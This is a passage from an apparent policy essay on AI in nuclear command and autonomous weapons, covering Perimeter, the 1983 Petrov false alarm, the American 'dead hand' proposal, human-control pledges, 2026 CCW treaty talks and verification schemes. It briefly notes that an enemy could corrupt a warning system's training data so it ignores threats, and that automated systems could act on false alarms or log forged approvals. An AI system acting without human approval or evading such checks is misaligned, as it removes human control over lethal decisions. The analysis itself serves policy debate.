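Perimeter threatened the United States only if the United States attacked first or the system malfunctioned. An American copy would not have reduced that threat, so the United States lost little by doing without one. Autonomous attack drones are different because they can destroy a rival's forces even if the rival has not attacked.

The United States also had less need for a fast reply, because submarines at sea are very hard to find. Suppose a state has 400 warheads in silos and 600 on submarines at sea. If it waits out a surprise attack, it may lose the 400, but it can still use the 600 a day or a week later. If 600 are enough to deter an attacker, the state gains little by replying within minutes. The submarines still need an order, and from 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force always kept a general airborne in a command plane that could send it. The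 Soviet Union had missile submarines too, but it kept more of its warheads on land.

This is weaker evidence of restraint because the system was secret. The Soviet Union did not explain its launch procedures to the United States, and Blair's article appeared only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. American officials could hardly have felt pressure to match a system they did not know about or understand. But they have now known about it for more than thirty years and still have not built one.

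### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but visual images from the satellites did not confirm the launches. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, and an investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

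Petrov drew on knowledge the computer lacked. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and that a real one would involve more than a handful of missiles. He also had reason to doubt the system because it had formally entered service only nine months earlier.

Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", although many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm had probably reached the General Staff automatically, and there is no evidence that anyone there considered acting on it. If they had, they could have obtained at most the preliminary command. The rule of waiting for explosions protected against mistakes by Petrov as well as by the computer.

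The incident shows that a person can catch an error that a machine misses, but not how often people do. Podvig describes an accidental test from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake. The remaining centre put its unit on alert, an error that a human check should have stopped, although it did not involve a launch.

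Better warning systems may make this kind of scepticism rarer. Suppose a real attack has a chance of 1 in 100,000 on any night, and the system raises a false alarm on one night in 100. Officers would see three or four false alarms a year and learn to doubt them. If engineers cut the rate to one night in 10,000, false alarms would come about once in 27 years, and most officers would never see one. They would probably trust the system completely, yet ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. These figures are invented, but the problem is practical. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is modernising its nuclear command systems and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present warnings.

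### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) proposed that the United States consider an automated response system of its own, mainly because of the speed and stealth of new Russian and Chinese missiles rather than the existence of Perimeter. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and one from a submarine about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. Stealthy cruise missiles could also destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them. Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the strike.

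The proposed American system would give a machine more authority than the Soviet Union gave Perimeter. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) saw "eerie similarities" between the two, but the American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, whereas Perimeter had to wait for explosions. Under the American system, a false alarm like the one in 1983 could therefore lead directly to a launch.

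Lowther and McGiffin also considered building forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate later. They objected that this would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of the country's leaders and damage to its arsenal. But a faster response would not save those Americans either, since it cannot stop missiles already in flight. It helps only if it deters the attack, and submarines that survive a first strike provide much the same deterrent without the risk of a mistaken launch. Lowther and McGiffin's objection about the loss of leaders is stronger, because submarines do not solve the problem of who gives the order. More backup command posts staffed by people would address that problem directly.

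Proponents of the proposal partly concede a technical weakness, which is that a system has no series of nuclear wars to learn from. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, adds that a system may do well in simulations and still fail in real operations, and that an enemy could corrupt its training data so that it ignores certain threats.

O'Brien replied within a month in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Lowther and McGiffin renewed their argument in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), but the Pentagon has not adopted it. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

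### Pledges and laws

Most of the largest nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes two of these promises and demands human control of all nuclear command systems. It passed 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

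| State | Public position | Vote on the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (with China, November 2024) | Against |
| China | The same statement | Abstained |
| Britain and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Against |
| Russia | No comparable pledge | Against |

The British and French pledge, which the United States had joined in 2022, covers more than the US–China statement. If software wrongly reported an attack and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would have controlled the decision, as the US–China statement requires. But software alone would have informed that decision, which the British and French wording seems to rule out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration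 into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) that the gravest risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", including through conventional intelligence systems, rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons.

According to RSIS, Russia argued that the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Their votes therefore show reluctance to let other states define human control for them, but are not evidence that they want machines to launch missiles.

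The newest understanding between the United States and China is broader and vaguer. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would surely count as a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

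A law would bind American forces more firmly than these statements. But the nuclear ban in the Senate committee's defence bill covers only the "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association reports that the committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The committee's text would therefore let an AI program draw up the list of cities and bases to strike, as long as a person ordered the attack. Congress had not passed the bill in October, when the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

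### Whether anyone could check the pledges

Perimeter shows how hard it would be to verify human control over nuclear launch. US intelligence saw the test missiles in 1984, but more than forty years later experts still disagree about whether the system could turn sensor data into a launch order without a person's involvement. As with drones, the answer depends partly on software, which satellites cannot see and no nuclear power is likely to show a rival.

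Governments could still make the pledges more specific. The resolution urges nuclear states to publish how they keep humans in control, and Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. For example, two states could each promise that two officers must use separate sensors to confirm any warning before it reaches the president. Neither could verify the other's promise, but each could question the other's officers about it in detail. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests referring to commercial testing standards for AI, which are already partly public. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that every nuclear-armed country also review its own systems for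 ways AI could cause a failure.

Verification matters less for nuclear launch than it would for drones, because a state has its own reason to keep a promise of human control. A mistaken launch would probably lead to the state's own destruction, whatever its rival's software did. This reason holds only while the state believes that enough of its weapons would survive an attack if it waited to launch them.

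### Conventional threats to nuclear forces

Autonomous weapons could undermine that belief even without nuclear warheads. If drones hunted mobile launchers and cut the survival rate from the Soviet planners' 15% to 5%, the surviving forces could destroy about 27 targets instead of 80. A government in that position could build three times as many launchers or hide them better. It could also launch on warning or let a machine order the retaliation, which would be faster and probably cheaper.

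Submarines are harder to threaten. Suppose they patrol 10 million square kilometres of ocean, and an underwater drone moving at 10 km/h can detect one within 5 km on either side. The drone searches 100 square kilometres an hour, so a thousand drones would need 100 hours to cover the area once, and a submarine could travel 1,000 km in that time. Drones that waited outside a port and followed each submarine as it left would do better. But even if they could track each of ten submarines with a probability of 90%, the chance of tracking all ten at once would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and a single submarine that escaped could carry dozens of warheads.

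No state is publicly known to have come close to this. If one did, it would struggle to keep a human in the loop. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an operator could not easily authorize an attack by a drone trailing a submarine.

The evidence is stronger for attacks on bombers and radars. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that is used to detect nuclear missiles. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields that housed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, which suggests that a nuclear power can tolerate some losses of this kind. But Russia still had its submarines and most of its missiles, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to follow up.

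Russia has widened the conditions under which it might launch first. Podvig reports that the country's 2020 doctrine allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data about a ballistic missile attack, and that a 2024 amendment added a "massive launch" of air and space weapons, which could include a large wave of drones. He cautions that Russia may have meant this to create uncertainty and may not have changed its actual procedures.

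Some headquarters and cables serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a state that attacks them to stop a rival's tanks might also cut off the rival's missile crews. If Perimeter still works as Podvig describes, such an attack could help meet the condition that the leadership has gone silent, though not the condition that nuclear weapons have exploded. A drone that searches for radar signals without a link to its operators will attack a missile-warning radar if the signal resembles one on its target list. A human pilot might make the same mistake, but a commander who learned of it could call off the next attack. The drone's makers would have to exclude such radars before launch, so they would need to know what those radars' signals look like.

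## Negotiations on a treaty and on smaller agreements

Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. In November 2026 its members failed to agree to negotiate binding rules. They extended the talks by two years and left open whether the result will be a treaty.

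### How one state can stop the talks

The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so the chair can adopt a text only if no party objects. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that all of them would accept the text would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Governments do not object at random, but the example shows why drafters tend to remove whatever a single determined state dislikes.

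Requiring consensus also makes the states with the most weapons more willing to take part, because no majority can outvote them, and a rule on weapons achieves less if those states stay outside it. But states can also use their veto to block procedural decisions. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, describes how Russia kept two annual CCW meetings from adopting their agendas the week before the review conference. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Its main target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The United States objected to Russia's conditions.

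Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites The Guardian as reporting that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties added a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### A draft that bans some weapons and regulates others

In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature" (quoted by the group's chair in United Nations, 2026). The group worked on a two-tier draft that would ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions for using the rest.

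The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE (2025) tells states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war. States could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing counter-measures. They could use other autonomous weapons only if they distinguished civilians from military targets, avoided disproportionate harm and took precautions. The draft also refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

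The ban's scope depends on the word "cannot". A drone that attacks any vehicle it detects would be unlawful in a town but might be lawful in a desert that civilians have left. If the word is read strictly, the ban would therefore cover very few weapons. It would still add to existing law by restricting manufacture and transfer as well as use, but most of the practical limits would have to come from the second tier.

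That tier lost several safeguards in September 2026. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats worked on the text for about 15 hours in a closed session. They removed requirements that weapons function predictably and reliably and that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike. According to the Post, each country had about ten lawyers there, nearly twice as many people as other delegations. The Post based its account on documents and three unnamed sources.

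The experts adopted their report on 4 September, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that diplomats and arms control experts considered the report the most substantial progress in more than a decade, although it was not binding. Human Rights Watch was less satisfied with the text but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). More than 70 states had already accepted the group's draft elements as such a basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

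### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what should follow. Beforehand, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes an Irish-led plan for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 to produce a draft protocol by the end of that year. The proposal that had majority support at the conference allowed until 2028.

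*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording became weaker over the week. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but other reports confirm the outcome.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
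| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version, even though that version no longer promised a binding treaty. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The conference ended shortly before 5:00 on Saturday morning.

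JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

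The Swiss have a point, because the group's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument and it must now draft the instrument itself. But any party can block a binding version in 2028, and the states that objected this time have given no sign that they will change their minds by then.

### What each side wants

The main legal dispute is whether the existing laws of war are enough. The United States prefers voluntary norms and controls that each state imposes on itself to a treaty. Its best argument is that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and that a treaty written now could ban a future machine that spares more civilians than a human pilot would. Mathis (2026), in *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’*, also gives a strategic reason: American officials see a possible "major conflict" with China and do not want to limit their ability to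 fight.

Russia also argues that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and says the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests. It can reasonably add that rules the major military powers reject will not govern the wars where these weapons matter most. But a state content with existing law should lose little by agreeing that people must verify targets. The removal of that clause suggests that the two powers object to the content of new rules as well as disputing the need for them.

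States that want a treaty answer that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group. Their argument is strongest for a drone that finds a truck forty minutes after launch. The law requires someone to judge whether the attack is lawful, but does not specify whether they can do so before anyone has seen the truck. A treaty could settle that. These states also want a treaty in place before armies come to depend on the weapons. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

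Counts of the treaty's supporters range from 50 to more than 100 because they use different criteria. The count of 50 includes only states that signed a particular call for a mandate, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The Red Cross bases its case on predictability, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot apply the law to it. Campaign groups emphasize responsibility more. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the experts, welcomed the draft's principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that delay would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

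China would accept a ban that used its own narrow definition, because it argues that states agree more easily on a small category of weapons. But the November talks broke down over whether to mention prohibitions at all, before states had to agree on how many weapons the prohibitions should cover.

Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the world needed rules for AI in weapons as urgently as it needed to stop the spread of nuclear arms. But Ukraine is short of soldiers and relies heavily on drones, so it could sincerely want such rules and still refuse any that don't also bind Russia.

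### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the CCW

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so one state cannot block a decision. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and arranged consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. A year later, 164 states supported a resolution that urged the CCW to finish its work with a view to future negotiations, while six opposed it and seven abstained. The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, joined Russia in voting against the 2025 one.

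These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can also adopt a treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which approved it by vote within a week. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Russia has never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify.

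Willing states could also negotiate among themselves, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Løvold reports that before the November conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway to prepare a "parallel process" of this kind. Such a process could produce stricter rules sooner, but the United States and Russia would probably not join.

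### Whether a treaty could restrain states outside it

The main objection to such a treaty is that it would bind only the states that comply with it, so a member would give up a weapon while its most dangerous rival kept it. Supporters reply that a ban makes the weapon more costly even for states outside the treaty, because suppliers, investors and allies avoid it.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma model, switching to full autonomy gains a state one point whatever its rival does, so holding back becomes the better choice only if stigma takes away more than one point. A smaller loss would not change the state's best choice, however widely people share the disapproval.

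Some evidence suggests that the stigma of a ban can affect companies even in countries that have not joined it. The American company Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, although the United States had not joined the ban on them, and cited the difficulty of getting sales approved in the political climate. But the stigma did not stop the United States from sending cluster munitions from its existing stocks to Ukraine in 2023 to help it fight Russia.

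The mine ban provides stronger evidence for the objection. Russia never joined, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave. Ukraine, which could not complete a withdrawal during a war, declared that it was suspending the treaty. These countries had followed the ban for years although Russia did not, so the treaty had a real effect, but it did not hold where the threat was greatest.

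A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably follow the same pattern. It could discourage exports and keep many states from developing the weapons, so fewer armies and armed groups would have them. It would do much less to restrain Russia, which already faces heavy sanctions and has little reputation left to lose on this subject. For a state that borders Russia, counter-measures would matter more than whether Russia opposed or signed the treaty.

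### What inspectors could check

Even if all the major powers joined a treaty, inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because the setting that requires human approval is in software that crews can change once the inspectors have left. Proposed verification methods would therefore check something other than the drone.

Jürgen Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013 that states keep sealed records of each attack. The control station would store the images, the time and the operator's decision. A program would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and the state would deposit the code with an international body. After a disputed attack, the state would hand over the record, and inspectors would recompute the code and check whether it matched the deposited one.

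This would expose later editing, but not a false approval that the software had written at the time of the attack. Suppose 2% of a state's attacks have no real approval, and inspectors examine 200 records at random. They have a 98% chance of finding at least one false record if they can recognise every one, but only a 33% chance if they can recognise one in ten. Timing would reveal some forgeries, for example if one officer had apparently approved 40 targets in 20 seconds. But a station's record ends when the radio link fails, which is when a drone is most likely to be acting alone. Armies would also hesitate to reveal their tactics and sensor images during a war.

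**Limits on numbers** work better for large weapons than for small ones. States can use satellites to count each other's uncrewed warships in port, but they can't see small drones being assembled inside a workshop. If a treaty allowed each side 10,000 armed drones, a state that already had 10,000 and made 300,000 a month could double its stock by hiding one day's output.

Outsiders can more easily check **limits on areas** if the limits apply to every armed drone. Under a rule against autonomous attacks in cities, investigators would have to prove that no human approved a strike. If a rule instead banned all drone attacks within 5 km of a nuclear power station, they would only have to establish where the attack happened and whose drone it was. But states would also have to give up attacks that people control, as they would under a ban on all small armed drones.

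**A ban on targeting people** would remove the weapons that many governments and campaigners find most objectionable. Investigators might be able to verify it partly from wreckage, because a target list that included people would be strong evidence of a breach. They could read the list in the Zaporizhzhia drone only because Russia had not encrypted it. Like Ukraine's rule, the ban would not protect people inside vehicles.

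None of these measures would give a state confidence that its rival had kept a human in the loop for every strike. Limits on areas and on large weapons come closest to being enforceable because enforcing them does not require knowing whether a human was in the loop.

### Smaller agreements

States can reduce some escalation risks without agreeing on which weapons to ban. They already have several measures for doing this with crewed forces, but no agreement in force specifically covers encounters between autonomous weapons.

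| Step | Escalation risk it could reduce | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration of 2023 | Attacks caused by poor testing or misplaced trust | In effect but voluntary, without Russia or China |
| Agreement on autonomous incidents | Machines reacting to each other | Proposed |
| Marked zones | Too little time to decide | Proposed for autonomous weapons |
| Hotlines | Mistaking an error for an ordered attack | Exist between the major powers, with no special rules for autonomous weapons |

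The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. They agree to review the legality of military AI, test it, train its users to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These practices benefit a state whatever its rival does. But nobody checks whether the endorsers comply, and the declaration allows fully autonomous weapons.

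An agreement on incidents would regulate what weapons do when they meet. The model is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other, and the danger of collisions was growing. The two navies agreed to signal their intentions, to meet every year to review incidents, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. The agreement did not require them to reduce their fleets or reveal how any weapon worked.

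Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. In the strait between states A and B, the chain of attacks began when A's robot boat pointed its radar at B's drone. If both sides had promised not to aim targeting radars at each other's machines, and had programmed their machines accordingly, the exchange would not have started. Each side could also detect a breach with its own sensors, which avoids the verification problem. However, a state might exploit a cautious machine by repeatedly sailing close to it, so the rules would have to cover harassment too.

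The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union does not cover drones, because it defines aircraft as manned. In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the American operators brought the drone down in the water. Amending the agreement to delete the word "manned" would be a modest first step.

Marked zones would keep armed machines apart. Suppose A and B kept theirs out of a band 10 km wide in the middle of the strait. A drone flying at 50 m/s would need 200 seconds to cross it. A's operators need two minutes to rule out an exercise and three more to contact the capital, so they would have time for the first step but not both. Allowing time for both would require a band 15 km wide, half the width of the strait. A drone that had lost GPS could also enter the band by mistake, so both sides would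 need to agree to call each other before firing on a drone that crossed the line.

Hotlines make such calls possible, but the other side may not answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. A call would also come too late to stop machines that exchange fire within a minute. It could still prevent further fire if B admitted that its drone had malfunctioned and switched off others with the same software. A would have more reason to believe B if the two had agreed in advance to share a drone's records within hours of an incident.
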